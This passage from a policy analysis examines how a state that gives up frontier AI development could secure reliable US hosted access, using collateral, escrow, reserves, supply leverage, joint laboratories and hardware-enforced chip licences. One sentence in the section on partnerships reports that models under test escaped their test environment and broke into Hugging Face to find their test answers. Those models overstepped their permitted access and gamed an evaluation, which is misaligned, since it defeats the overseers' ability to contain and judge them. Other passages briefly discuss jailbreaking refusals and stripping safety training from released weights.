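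A drafter could look for a rebuild time that meets both sides' needs. Suppose inspectors would take three months to notice a restart, and the other signatories three more to agree on a response. Any rebuild time longer than six months would protect those signatories, and extending it further would add little except to the state's dependence. The example state might find that its ministries could manage for nine months on downloaded models before serious harm began. A rebuild time of seven or eight months would then suit both sides. If the inspectors were much slower, or the ministries could manage for only three months, no rebuild time would satisfy both sides. Either the state would have to accept more exposure than it wanted, or the others would have to accept a weaker renunciation.

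## Arranging the exchange so that breaking it costs the promisor

In the worked example, the United States gained 40 by breaking its promise to the example state, 22 more than the 18 in future cooperation it would have kept by honoring the promise. If breaking the promise also meant losing something it valued at more than 22, the United States would do better to keep its word. Anything it would lose in this way is collateral, whether a deposit of money, a data center on foreign soil or a supply of parts that other states could cut off.

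If one unit stood for $100 million, the collateral would have to be worth $2.2 billion. That would have bought about 70,000 H100 chips in 2025.

### How much collateral is enough

The 22 in the example is a minimum. Patell and Guest model a promisor with overwhelming power, which no longer needs anyone's cooperation. They find that a deposit works in that case only if it is at least as large as the whole gain from breaking the promise, which would be 40 in the example. A new president who placed no value on the example state's cooperation would also need to have 40 at stake.

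How well collateral deters Washington from breaking its promise depends on what the collateral is worth to Washington, not to the example state, and on how likely Washington thinks it is to lose it. If there is an even chance that the holder of a deposit would give in to American pressure and return it, the deposit has to be 44.

Deterring a small breach can take more collateral than deterring a large one, because small breaches can be harder to prove. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta 2026) describes a "soft kill switch", with which a supplier slows the service, lowers its accuracy or substitutes an older model, and can plausibly deny it. Suppose this would gain Washington only 5, but the example state had just one chance in ten of proving it. Washington's expected loss would be a tenth of the sum of the collateral and the 18 in future cooperation, so the collateral would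 have to be 32 to deter the breach. If the state had a one in four chance of proving it, collateral of 2 would be enough. Regularly testing the service against what American customers get would make such breaches easier to prove, and would probably cost far less than a bigger deposit.

### Exchanging in stages

Ukraine's bargain included a well-designed exchange. In an annex to the *Trilateral Statement* (1994), Russia agreed to deliver reactor fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium within ten months, and Ukraine agreed to send at least 200 warheads to Russia by the same date. The *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1994) describe the two deliveries as "simultaneous actions." Ukrainian representatives would monitor the dismantling of the warheads. The 200 warheads were about a tenth of Ukraine's strategic arsenal, so if the fuel had not come, Ukraine could have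 stopped with most of its bargaining power intact.

The security assurances could not arrive in installments like the fuel, because Ukraine needed them most after the last warhead had gone.

Hosted access is more like the assurances than the fuel, because the example state would close its laboratory once, while Washington would owe it a service every year for ten years. Suppose instead that the state closes the laboratory slowly, over eight years, and the value of its cooperation falls by 1 a year from 10 to 2. A promisor that looks ahead takes into account from the start that cooperation will be worth less in the later years.

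| Years after signing | Value of the state's cooperation that year | Future cooperation, as Washington values it | Collateral needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 39 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 30 | 10 |
| 4 | 6 | 23 | 17 |
| 6 | 4 | 19 | 21 |
| 8 | 2 | 18 | 22 |

With a gradual closure, Washington could start with a very small deposit and add to it as the laboratory shrinks. But the state still ends up needing a deposit of 22, the same as if it had closed the laboratory on the first day, because staging protects the state only while it has something left to withhold.

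The state can also ask for more of its payment in things Washington cannot take back, such as money or delivered chips. These don't help keep the service running, but they reduce what the state loses if the service stops.

The two sides will disagree about the order of the stages. The example state would rather cancel equipment orders first and dissolve its core team last, since the team takes longest to replace. The promisor would want the opposite, for the same reason that Cliff and colleagues advised disarming states to get rid of their stocks and plants before the last warhead. A possible compromise is to follow the promisor's order, but carry out each stage only after the matching part of the deposit has arrived.

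### Placing the promisor's assets in escrow

In an escrow, an independent third party holds assets for the parties to a contract and releases them only on agreed conditions. Patell and Guest consider escrow as a way for the United States to reassure its rivals, and find three difficulties.

One difficulty is deciding when to return the assets held in escrow. If the United States gets its deposit back after five years, it can wait until then to break its promise. In the example, even a small early repayment would reopen the gap. Patell and Guest therefore prefer an asset that its owner can keep using while it is in escrow, and suggest computing power. The United States would house many AI chips in a country it does not control and use them over the internet. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them.

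American-owned chips in the Gulf may already be starting to serve as similar collateral, though nobody designed the arrangement for that purpose. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* cites reports that the United Arab Emirates might import 500,000 chips a year, with a fifth going to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies running data centers there. That would put up to 400,000 American-owned chips a year on Emirati soil, worth about $12.5 billion at the 2025 price of an H100. The licences that Washington announced in 2025 covered far fewer chips.

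Chips make poor long-term collateral because they lose value quickly. If a deposit worth 22 lost a third of its value each year, it would be worth about 10 after two years. Washington would have to keep topping it up, and might stop long before it broke the promise. The chips would also belong to companies, so losing them would hurt Amazon's or Microsoft's shareholders first, and Washington only if the companies complained loudly enough. They probably would, as American businesses did over the Fable 5 shutdown.

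Another difficulty is that a deposit large enough to deter a country made vastly richer by AI might be too large for any Congress to approve. Patell and Guest suggest making the deposit grow with the American economy, or using objects that AI would not make more plentiful, such as prized historical artifacts. The example state only needs to deter Washington from switching off a service to win a trade dispute, and a few billion dollars might be enough for that.

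Patell and Guest's remaining worry is that a very powerful United States could take the deposit back by force. Their partial answer is that the holder could destroy the assets as soon as it saw a breach, so Washington would have to attack two targets at once. In the example state's case, Washington is far more likely to lean on the holder through trade or banking. It is hard to find a holder that could resist:

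- Switzerland or another small neutral state would have little reason to cheat, but depends on American markets.
- An international organization has no territory of its own, so the assets would sit in some member state that Washington could pressure.
- China could withstand the pressure, but it would have every reason to find a breach, and no American president would hand it the deposit.
- The example state would be the most willing to act. It might also be tempted to allege a breach in order to keep the money.

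Splitting the deposit among several holders would be safer than relying on one, because Washington would have to win over most of them. Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, so states can hold a great power's money against its will. But the United States was one of those governments, and a group holding Washington's money would have to do so without American banks.

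Patell and Guest also describe arrangements with no human holder, in which American assets would lock or degrade automatically on evidence of a breach. They compare this to the snapback clause in the Iran deal. There would be no holder for a government to talk out of acting, but a false alarm could do great damage. Such arrangements depend partly on locks built into chips, which raise technical problems.

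They think the United States is very unlikely to agree to any of this today. That judgment is about deposits big enough to protect a rival's survival. A deposit of $2.2 billion is a much smaller request, though Congress might still object to a foreign body deciding whether the United States had kept its word.

### Keeping a reserve

A reserve reduces what Washington can gain by breaking the promise, though it doesn't increase what Washington loses. A state that can get through six months without hosted models has less reason to make concessions. If its reserve cut Washington's gain from 40 to 18, the state would need no collateral.

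A state can stockpile older AI models and the chips to run them, although Leicht's objection that "you can't stockpile AI capability" is true of the newest capability. Brookings recommends that middle powers jointly buy and maintain strategic inventories of advanced chips and keep open-weight models as a fallback. If the example state's ministries and hospitals needed 5,000 H100s (an invented figure) to keep their most important services running, the chips would cost about $160 million at 2025 prices. Chips too old for frontier training can still run models, so the reserve could last some years, and the state could use it for ordinary work in the meantime.

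Models age faster, so a copy stored on the day of signing would be a poor substitute for the frontier two years later, and the state would need a fresh copy at least once a year. It could download open-weight models for free. To store the best closed models, it would need the weights from their owners, who have good reasons to withhold them. Patell and Guest note that anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests.

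#### A copy with a third party

The owner might be willing to leave a copy with someone both sides trust. Microsoft has promised something like this for its cloud business. ITPro's *Microsoft says it’ll protect EU cloud customers from shutdown demands* reports that the company will keep back-up copies of its code in a secure repository in Switzerland and give its European partners the legal right to use them if it is forced to suspend services. Microsoft also makes what it describes as a legally binding commitment to contest any order to suspend its European cloud operations, in court if necessary.

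A lawsuit would not have helped much against the June controls on Fable 5, which lasted 18 days. The promise of stored code is more valuable, but it covers cloud software, and European partners would still need their own chips and engineers to run the software. US law might also apply to the copy. Brookings notes that US export rules already cover some chipmaking equipment made abroad with American technology.

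#### What the nuclear fuel bank's rules would mean for AI

The reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan offers ready-made rules. The IAEA sets conditions for buying the uranium and also limits its use. A buyer may use it only in power reactors, and may not enrich it further or pass it on without the agency's consent.

Some of these rules would suit a bank of model weights well. A state could run the models but not train them further, copy them or give them to others. The safest way to enforce this would be for the bank to keep the weights and sell access to them. The renouncing state would then depend on the bank and its host country rather than on the promisor alone.

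Other fuel bank rules would also need to change for AI. A state can use the fuel bank only if it cannot get uranium anywhere else. That condition would almost never hold for AI, because there is always some open-weight model to download. An AI bank should instead set a standard for what counts as a substitute, for instance a model within six months of the frontier. A state is also ineligible for the fuel bank while the IAEA's board is considering an inspection issue about it. Under the same rule in an AI bank, a promisor with a seat on the board could raise an issue on the day it cut off a state's service, then keep the issue open to block the state from getting help. Only a finding made before the cut-off should make a state ineligible.

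The bank would also need new weights with every generation of models, and the promisor could stop sending them. The renouncing state would at least see this happen and have some months of warning.

A British-led proposal, which the IAEA set out in a draft model agreement, addresses the promisor's motive more directly. The supplier state promises not to interrupt enrichment services or fuel deliveries, and to demand nothing beyond compliance with its international obligations and published licensing standards. In the example, Washington gains its 40 by demanding a trade concession, which this clause would expressly prohibit. The agreement should specify the licensing standards in force at signing, because the supplier could otherwise publish new ones and demand compliance, as the United States did with India in 1978.

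#### Data centers on home soil

A secure data center of the kind Forethought recommends would give the example state some physical control, and the foreign company's chips inside could also serve as collateral. But physical control would not guarantee legal control because, as Gupta points out, the US CLOUD Act lets American authorities demand data from American companies wherever they store it.

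A data center is also easy to find and hard to protect. In early March 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) describes structural damage, power cuts and water damage from firefighting. Amazon's guards, fences and cameras could keep out intruders but not missiles. Amazon groups its data centers so that others can take over when one fails, but the groups in a region are within 100 kilometers of each other, and drones can reach all of them.

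Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that six months later, Amazon could not recover customer data stored only in one of its three Emirati zones, and its Bahrain region was effectively offline. The Emirates was considering underground data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

According to Gupta, Iran had named 18 technology companies, including Microsoft, Google and Nvidia, as legitimate military targets. A state that hosts American servers as insurance against Washington may therefore become a target for some of Washington's enemies. The example state could reduce this risk by keeping its stored weights and some of its chips in several places, including an ally's territory.

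### Trading supplies for access

Some states already hold a kind of collateral because the American AI industry cannot run without what they supply. Brookings lists lithography machines (which print circuits onto chips), optics, wafers, chip materials and high-bandwidth memory, supplied by Europe, Japan and South Korea. If the example state supplied something like this, and would really stop supplying it if its AI access ended, the supply would need to be worth only about 2.4 a year to Washington. At δ = 0.9, losing 2.4 in every later year is about as large a loss to Washington as losing a deposit of 22.

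The supplies differ in how quickly a stoppage would hurt. High-bandwidth memory goes into every leading AI chip, so a halt in Korean deliveries would reduce American chip supply as soon as inventories ran out. Lithography machines last for years, so a Dutch refusal to ship new ones would mostly slow future expansion, and it would hit TSMC in Taiwan before any American company. Either country would also lose some of its best export earnings, which Washington would consider when judging whether the threat was serious.

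Forethought proposes that middle powers make full use of this leverage by keeping the United States supplied with chips in return for continued access to frontier AI. If the United States refused, they would turn to China and, as a last resort, sell it the chips and chipmaking equipment that now go to America. Forethought admits that this is far outside what governments currently consider. It thinks the threat must be believable to work, since China is the only other source of frontier AI.

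Forethought also sees that this leverage may not last, because a United States with superintelligence might no longer need Dutch machines or Korean memory. Forethought's most extreme proposal, which it credits to the AI Futures Project, is to give allies kill switches that would let them destroy American data centers if Washington withdrew access. A related idea is to put the data centers somewhere easy to attack, such as space.

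In principle this solves the timing problem, because the collateral would grow along with American power. But the threat is far out of proportion to most of the breaches it is meant to prevent. Nobody would believe that the Netherlands would blow up a data center in Texas because Dutch ministries were getting an older model, and an ally that did so would be at war with the United States. Hackers could also try to set off the switches. The proposal makes sense only for the scenario Forethought has in mind, in which the alternative is permanent American domination.

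Brookings takes nearly the opposite view, that these supply positions "should not be treated as instruments of pressure." It expects Washington to react even to a cautious common effort by middle powers, perhaps by attaching conditions to chip licences, tightening cloud contract terms, using security ties to discourage members, or imposing tariffs on semiconductors. It argues that openly using supplies as a threat would invite the confrontation that a sensible strategy should avoid. Brookings would rather make the mutual dependence more visible and better organized, and treat it as a reason for restraint on all sides.

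The two positions are closer than they sound, because dependence restrains Washington by making it fear a loss. They disagree over whether to say so. Stating it in a contract beforehand seems better than raising it in a crisis. A Korean memory agreement could state that priority deliveries last as long as agreed access does, so that neither government would have to threaten the other later. Washington might still take offense, and a state that hosts American troops has more to lose from that than a neutral one.

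Allies still need such terms. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the administration was still blocking allies from the most powerful models after it lifted the June controls, and that shared values and security interests no longer secure access by themselves. The Emirates did better, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*. It reports that Washington gave G42 almost unrestricted access to the most advanced American AI technology, probably in part to reward a vocal supporter in the Iran war, and that the Trump family's financial ties to G42's royal owner may have helped. A favor granted for such reasons can end when the president who granted it leaves office, so the Emirates would be wise to use it to get chips delivered soon.

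### States with little to withhold

Most countries make nothing the American AI industry needs, such as lithography machines or memory chips, and a threat to buy from China means little if their market is small. Stronger states could protect them by treating a breach against one customer as a breach against all, but it is hard to see why South Korea would stop exporting memory chips because a country it barely trades with had lost access to American AI.

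A weaker state can obtain an escrow without owning anything, provided the promisor wants the renunciation enough to pay for it. The example state has such a promisor only until its laboratory closes, so the negotiations are its one chance to secure collateral that will outlast its bargaining advantage. It should probably accept a smaller payment in exchange for a larger deposit. A state with neither a laboratory nor a scarce supply never gets this chance, but it can still keep a reserve and join treaties alongside states that the promisor needs.

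### Owning a laboratory jointly instead of renouncing

States that distrust every form of collateral could pool their resources and build frontier AI together. Abecassis and colleagues argue that countries without frontier AI must otherwise either depend on a foreign supplier that can degrade or withdraw its models, or use less AI and fall behind. They reject importing closed models because the supplier could cut off access, and they expect security agencies to press companies not to release the most dangerous open models. National champions are expensive and duplicate each other's work. They conclude that only a multinational partnership could reach the frontier and protect its members' sovereignty at an affordable cost.

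The partnership would have a few core facilities, shared costs and guaranteed access for its members. Abecassis and colleagues add that members with different interests would find it hard to agree to withhold the technology from anyone. Iran owned a share in the Eurodif uranium plant but never received fuel from it. A joint AI laboratory could avoid this problem by letting each member keep a complete copy of the weights at home, where no partner could stop it from using them, though each extra copy would give thieves another one to steal.

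In *Access is Not Safety*, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey use events from 2026 to argue for partnership over customer access. On June 2, Anthropic gave the EU's cybersecurity agency and NATO access to Mythos 5, and ten days later Washington cut it off. In July, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to look for the answers to their test. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey argue that even a customer with secure access has no say in how companies train and test such models, whereas a member of a partnership would. They concede that a partnership would not automatically be careful.

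The main obstacle is computing power. Abecassis and colleagues found that the known AI clusters in the G7 countries other than the United States held 79,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025, about an eighth of Epoch AI's estimate for the smallest of the five frontier developers. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together appear to have less computing power than one Amazon site in Indiana that serves Anthropic. Abecassis and colleagues counted on five European "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027, but Brookings now expects the first to open around mid-2028. New methods let data centers in different countries work on the same training run, but Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey acknowledge that nobody has shown the newest of these to work at the scale of the largest models. Most of the chips would still come from American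 companies.

Leicht would import frontier AI and spend the effort on better contracts. He wants governments to negotiate framework agreements with the major developers, in place of the ordinary subscriptions that companies can change at will, and he matches each risk with a remedy:

1. The supplier raises prices or delivers weaker versions. The importer builds its software and data centers so that it can switch to another model.
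2. The supplier runs short of computing power and serves others first. The importer buys from providers in several places, such as Norway, the Gulf and its own territory.
3. The supplier cuts the importer off. The importer runs its most sensitive applications on secure infrastructure of its own, with an ally's developer as a fallback.

Leicht admits that nobody can entirely escape the third risk, but thinks an exporter would hesitate because a cut-off would ruin its credibility for a long time. He wrote this before Washington barred every foreigner from Fable 5. American companies were selling the model abroad again within three weeks of the ban. His favorite example of a good import deal, an agreement between Britain and the United States, had already stalled when he wrote.

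Leicht's argument is stronger on cost. If ten countries split the leading cluster that Abecassis and colleagues project for 2028, each would pay about $2 billion before paying for staff, power or experiments, and the partnership would need another cluster soon afterwards. Membership would also provide less security than it seems to, at least at first, because Washington could refuse to license the chips. But the partnership would have some value even without reaching the frontier. A joint laboratory a year behind would serve several countries as the fallback developer that Leicht recommends.

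Brookings uses Airbus and Gaia-X to show how a serious joint project differs from a declaration. Airbus had a company, a balance sheet, responsibility for delivery and customers with binding orders. Gaia-X, a European attempt at a shared cloud, had a standards association, little capital and no product that any one party was responsible for, and it never produced a competitor to the American cloud companies. Brookings proposes giving members access in proportion to what they contribute in money, energy, data or purchases, and requiring a supermajority for large decisions so that no member can dominate the project or block a decision alone. A small state with cheap electricity could do well under those rules, but a state with nothing to contribute would be a customer again.

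A joint laboratory would leave more places where someone could build or steal a dangerous model than renunciation would, but fewer than ten national programs would. Belfield's plan for a single project led by the United States and its allies would reduce the number further, and the promisor would be the senior partner and very likely the host. The example state could offer to close its own laboratory in exchange for a place in a joint one. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would forbid this, because its limits on training apply to groups of states as well as single ones. Washington's offer leaves the question open, because it does not specify whether "frontier AI" covers models that the example state helps others build.

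## Building the promise into chips and models

A lock built into chips or models would prevent Washington from breaking its promise, whereas collateral only penalizes it for doing so. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee, a step taken now that makes some later action difficult or impossible. If the example state's hospitals ran a model that nobody in Washington could switch off, a president's incentive to do so would not matter.

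Most proposals for technically enforcing a great power's promise build the mechanism into chips, and some build it into the behavior of models. Nobody has yet built a mechanism that would hold against a great power, and one that did would remain in force even if it turned out to be a mistake.

### What goes on the chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes the most developed version, known as flexHEG. A sealed case holds the AI chip and a small second computer, the guarantee processor. Everything that goes into or out of the AI chip passes through this processor, which can encrypt it, keep records, sign statements about what the chip has done, and block work that breaks a rule. If someone cuts into the case, sensors make both chips wipe their secret keys. A harsher version also blows tiny fuses that permanently disable the AI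 chip.

Suppose a rule caps training runs at 10^26 FLOP. A single chip can count its own work, but a large run uses many thousands of chips. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) propose that each chip attach a list to all the data it sends, showing how much every chip has contributed so far. If chip A does 2,000 operations and passes its result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and passes it back, the list adds up to 3,000. A single running total would count A's work twice and reach 5,000.

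A developer could try to cheat by stopping at the limit, saving the partly trained model and loading it to start a "new" run. The device would therefore hold back large amounts of unexplained data for, say, three months. Reaching 10^27 FLOP this way would take ten restarts and at least 30 months.

Rules like this one are fairly easy to express in numbers, but many promises are not. For example, a device cannot detect whether someone is looking for a software flaw to repair it or to exploit it.

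Both sides must also trust the device. Dalrymple (2025), who came up with the concept, requires in *flexHEG* that the device give nobody a hidden way to spy on its owner. The proposals call for an open design that any government can examine and for inspectors in the factories. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests taking apart one in every thousand finished devices. If someone had slipped 1,000 doctored devices into the supply, these checks would have a 63% chance of catching at least one. If rivals still did not trust each other, each could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock whenever the two processors disagreed.

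### Who signs the rules

The rules have to change as AI does, so the guarantee processor accepts updates. It rejects any update that lacks the required number of digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. Each update also expires, so that owners cannot ignore a new rule. If the owner has installed nothing newer when an internal clock runs out, the chip stops or falls back to more limited use. Expiry is also the only dependable remote off-switch, because a chip's owner could block a stop signal but cannot forge a new licence.

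A state's protection therefore depends mostly on who holds the signing keys. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a study of how to govern AI agents, treats whoever holds the signing key as the real authority. If a treaty gave its council the power to change the rules but left the only key with an American chipmaker, an American export order could override the council. Belfield's on-chip switch, which is meant to discourage smuggling, would constrain the example state but not Washington.

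Aarne and Petrie's basic design requires every member of a small group of major states or blocs to sign each update. The alternative is a vote. If an update needs seven of ten votes, any state or group with four can block it. A major state with fewer than four would fear rules aimed at it, such as one slowing a type of chip that only it used, and would probably refuse to join without a veto. Smaller states could act together as one signatory. The example state would probably get a say only this way, and would first have to agree with its partners on how to use it.

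A licence for a particular device gives its signers more power than a general rule does, because they can withhold it from one country. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence signed by any one of several major states could be enough. If Washington refused to license the example state's cluster, Beijing or a bloc of smaller states could license it instead. If the licence needed all their signatures, any one of them could shut the cluster down by refusing to sign.

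### One licence cycle with three signatories

Suppose the signatories are the United States, China and a bloc of smaller states that includes the example state. Version 8 of the rules expires on March 31. In February the treaty's technical staff propose version 9, which fixes a software flaw and lowers the limit on training. All three sign. Chip owners everywhere download the file, or carry it in on a disk if their data center has no internet connection. Each chip checks the three signatures, installs version 9 and can no longer return to version 8. Version 9 expires on June 30, and the process repeats.

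If China refuses to sign, version 9 has only two signatures, so every chip rejects it, including those in the United States. The designers' earlier choices determine what happens when version 8 runs out.

| Rule when no new version is agreed | What happens on April 1 | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chips lock | All AI chips under the system stop, China's included | Any signatory can threaten a worldwide shutdown |
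| One signature extends the old version | Version 8 continues | A state can sign strict new rules and secretly extend the old ones for itself |
| Two signatures extend the old version | Version 8 continues if the United States and the bloc agree | Two signatories can together put pressure on the other |
| Chips fall back to permanent basic rules | Approved models keep running, but large training runs stop | Nobody can force owners to repair a flaw in the basic rules |

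A complete lock is most dangerous if the state that refuses has secretly found a way around the locks on its own chips, because it could then stop everyone else's computers and keep its own running.

The example state would do best with extensions that need two signatures and permanent basic rules as a fallback. Its hospitals could then keep running approved models whatever the great powers did. But under this arrangement, the bloc's refusal to sign an extension would do little harm to Washington either, because the old rules would stay in place and American companies could keep training under them. To put pressure on Washington, the bloc would need a separate veto over training runs.

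### A model that nobody can take back

Controlled deployment, as Petrie and colleagues call it, is the use that bears most directly on an access promise. The American developer encrypts a model's weights so that only certain devices in the example state can unlock them. The state's ministries send requests to those devices and get answers, as with a hosted model. The ministries cannot copy the weights or remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot read their requests or withdraw the model.

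The example state's copy of the model is permanent only if the chips that run it keep working. If those chips needed a new American signature every three months, Washington could stop both the chips and the model by not signing. The chips' basic rules would therefore have to allow that model forever.

Like open weights, a locked copy gives the state no claim on next year's model. Aarne and Petrie consider devices that would block deployment of a new model until its developer had shared it with other states. They think such devices would be hard to build without a trusted third party, and expect ordinary agreements to serve this purpose instead.

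Developers would also risk having their models stolen. According to Aarne and Petrie, a thief might need to break into only one device to extract a model. The example state would have thousands of these devices in its own buildings.

The harder objection is that Washington cannot stop the misuse of a model it cannot withdraw. Petrie and colleagues warn that the full danger of a model may become clear only long after its release. In June 2026, Washington's order took Fable 5 offline everywhere within hours. If locked copies had been running in twenty countries, Washington would have had to ask twenty governments to shut them down. The privacy that protects the example state's ministries would also hide a criminal or spy using the same machines.

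A compromise is to make access irrevocable for a limited time. Suppose Washington signed licences for twelve months and renewed them every three, so that the example state always had at least nine months of access left. If renewals stopped, its ministries would have that time to move to another model or to negotiate without an emergency. Petrie and colleagues describe a similar arrangement, in which states commit their own chips to a rule for a fixed period and renew early, so that a missed renewal is a warning to the others.

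A misused copy could also keep running for those nine months. The two sides could set a different period for each model, with a long licence for a model that has been on public sale for a year and a much shorter licence for the newest. The example state would then have its firmest rights to its second-best model, which is probably as much as a careful promisor should offer.

### A veto over training runs

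Aarne and Petrie also discuss mutual vetoes. In the simplest form, each bloc could disable much of the others' AI computing power by refusing to renew licences. A narrower form would cover only training runs that advance the frontier, which would need every bloc's signature. The veto is meant to give lagging states some leverage to make the leaders slow down or share, and Aarne and Petrie do not expect states to use it often.

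Requiring the bloc's signature on large American training runs would replace the bargaining power that the example state loses when it closes its laboratory. If Washington cut off the state's hosted access, the bloc could decline to sign the next run until the service came back. Refusing to sign does no damage, and the bloc can reverse it the next day, so it is a much more believable response to a dispute over a service contract than triggering a switch that destroys a data center.

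It is much harder to believe that Washington would agree. It would be giving a group of smaller states power over its most valuable industry, which they could use in disputes that have nothing to do with AI. Aarne and Petrie call guarantees that preserve the balance of power "a big ask." They expect leading states to prefer a narrower promise, such as not developing anything that would undermine other states' nuclear deterrents. A state that wants a veto has to ask for it early because, as they point out, the other states would be too far behind to insist on more by the time an unforeseen weapon appeared.

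#### How much of the world's computing power it covers

A veto is useful only while it covers most of the world's AI chips. Any state that can make chips can gradually escape it by going back to making chips without it. Aarne and Petrie think the gradual pace would at least give others time to react, and note that no state has a complete domestic supply chain for the best chips.

If new chips were made without locks, the locked share of the world's AI computing power might shrink quickly. Petrie and Aarne cite an Epoch AI finding that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. Suppose every AI chip in the world had a lock, and all new chips were then made without one. If total computing power kept growing at that pace, the locked share would fall to half after ten months and a quarter after twenty, or faster if old chips wore out.

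The same arithmetic applies at the start of the agreement. If all new chips had locks from the day of signing, half the world's computing power would still be unlocked after ten months and a quarter after twenty. Most of those older chips would be in the United States. The veto works only if Washington has too few unlocked chips for a training run that the bloc refuses to approve, so it would be weak in the first years, just when the example state had closed its laboratory.

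#### Whether locks are steadier than inspections

An agreement between two rivals may be less stable if it relies on locks than if it relies only on verification, in which devices report what chips have done and block nothing. Aarne and Petrie reach this view with a simple model. Each power values the present balance at 1, winning an AI race at 1.5 and losing at 0. An uncontrolled race has a 10% chance of ending in a catastrophe, which is also worth 0 to both. If p is the chance that the first to break the agreement wins, breaking it is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × p, which is more than 1 only if p is above about 74%. If winning is worth 2, the threshold drops to 56%.

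Under verification, the other side sees the breach and can start racing at once, so p stays fairly low. Under locks, a state that secretly unlocks its own chips gets a longer head start, because everyone else must first work out how to unlock theirs. It could also refuse to sign the update that fixes the flaw it is exploiting.

This argument depends on the victim of a breach being able to race. The example state has closed its laboratory, so it can't race, and a report proving that Washington broke its promise would not help it much. It therefore has more reason than China to prefer a lock.

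### Promises trained into the model

A developer can also train a model to refuse to help break a promise. Companies write documents, often called model specifications, that set out how a model should behave, and then train the model to comply, partly by rewarding answers that people rate highly. Patell and Guest suggest adding respect for other countries' sovereignty to these documents. *Mind The Gap* (2026) reports that the legal scholars Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi propose "treaty-following AI." Such an agent would follow its user's instructions but refuse any action that violated a particular treaty. Before acting, it would use some of its computing time to check whether the treaty allowed the action.

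Building a promise into a model works better for some promises than others. If China had promised not to use its models to break into the example state's computers, a model that refused to do so would be a direct safeguard. Such refusals would not protect a promise of access, since an official can order a service switched off without the model's help.

Even where the method fits, it has several problems.

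- Reliability. Users regularly get models to do things their developers trained them to refuse, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5. *Mind The Gap* sees a technical gap in treaty-following AI as well, because the idea assumes that a model can really reflect on a legal question and reach a decision. The model would also have to rely on what it was told. An official could describe an attack as a test of the government's own network.
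- Proof. The example state would have to know that the models it had heard of would refuse, and that no secret model existed that would comply. Patell and Guest consider the tools for checking the first claim immature. Checking the second might mean tracking most of the computing power in the United States.
- Retraining. The promisor holds the weights and could undo the refusal the day after an inspection, unless the hardware can show that the model has not changed.
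- Successors. A model would have to refuse to help build any successor that lacked the same rule, and the successor would have to do likewise. Patell and Guest expect this to be extremely difficult. They also think it dangerous, because developers may need to change a model's goals to correct mistakes, and the same method could fix a bad set of goals in place for good.
- Inventions. A model that refuses to help with an attack could still help to design a new material or drone that makes one possible. Banning all such work would also ban a good deal of useful science.

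For these reasons, Patell and Guest treat sovereignty clauses mainly as a signal, which is stronger if officials cannot easily remove the clauses. If developers publish their specifications, a government that wanted to remove a clause would have to do so publicly or keep a second version secret, and the example state might get some warning.

### What exists in late 2026

None of the full systems exists. In 2025 Petrie and colleagues wrote that achieving a very high standard of physical security and sophisticated checking "could take several years." Under Petrie and Aarne's more detailed plan, which had a budget of $10 million to $100 million, the parts could be in use within two to four years if they proved easy to add to existing chips. Building them into new chips, and waiting for those to replace the old ones at the frontier, would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer started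 work. Petrie and Aarne had hoped for large-scale use by 2027.

A year later, in April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still listed flexHEG-style proofs, hardware off-switches and hardware-enforced licences among the mechanisms that need more research and development. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, from the same month, found that full on-chip governance was not yet available for most hardware, but existing hardware could already protect a model's weights.

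Weight protection is the most developed because companies will pay for it. In January 2026 Nvidia announced the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 AI chips that encrypts all the data moving between them. VentureBeat describes it as the first system to do this for a whole rack. The example state's 27,500 Rubin chips would fill about 380 such racks, and an American developer might be willing to place a locked copy of a model on them. But Petrie and Aarne point out that secured chips run only firmware (a device's low-level software) signed by the manufacturer. The example state would therefore be trusting Nvidia, which is subject to American law.

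Other pieces exist as prototypes or designs. A talk at the security conference BSides Las Vegas (2025) presented tests of a self-destruct mechanism for AI chips that is triggered by tampering and uses products anyone can buy. A start-up called TamperSec is developing sealed cases for AI hardware, according to a recruitment notice by jonathan h on LessWrong. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small licence checks across each chip so that an attacker could not disable them all at one point. It also suggests that the chip could require consent from several parties before it runs.

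Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a way to avoid having to trust a chip. A device on every cable between a data center and the outside world would record a digital fingerprint of all the traffic. An auditor could later select some of the traffic and have a separate facility check that it matches the work the owner declared. They estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The device would be much quicker to build than a new chip, but it would detect a breach without preventing one.

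Lack of funding seems to explain much of the delay. Institute for Progress' *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* recommends a dedicated public research program. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, tomsmilton, the head of Amodo, a Sheffield company that works on AI verification, puts a similar case to the British government and discloses an interest in it.

If a chipmaker began work today, built-in locks would be in general use at the frontier between mid-2030 and late 2034, based on Petrie and Aarne's range. By then, between a third and four-fifths of the example state's ten-year agreement would have passed. The state could ask Washington to pay for the research and to install the locks as they become ready, but for the first years it would have to rely on collateral, reserves and the text of the agreement.

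## Writing the treaty: legal force, exit and response to a breach

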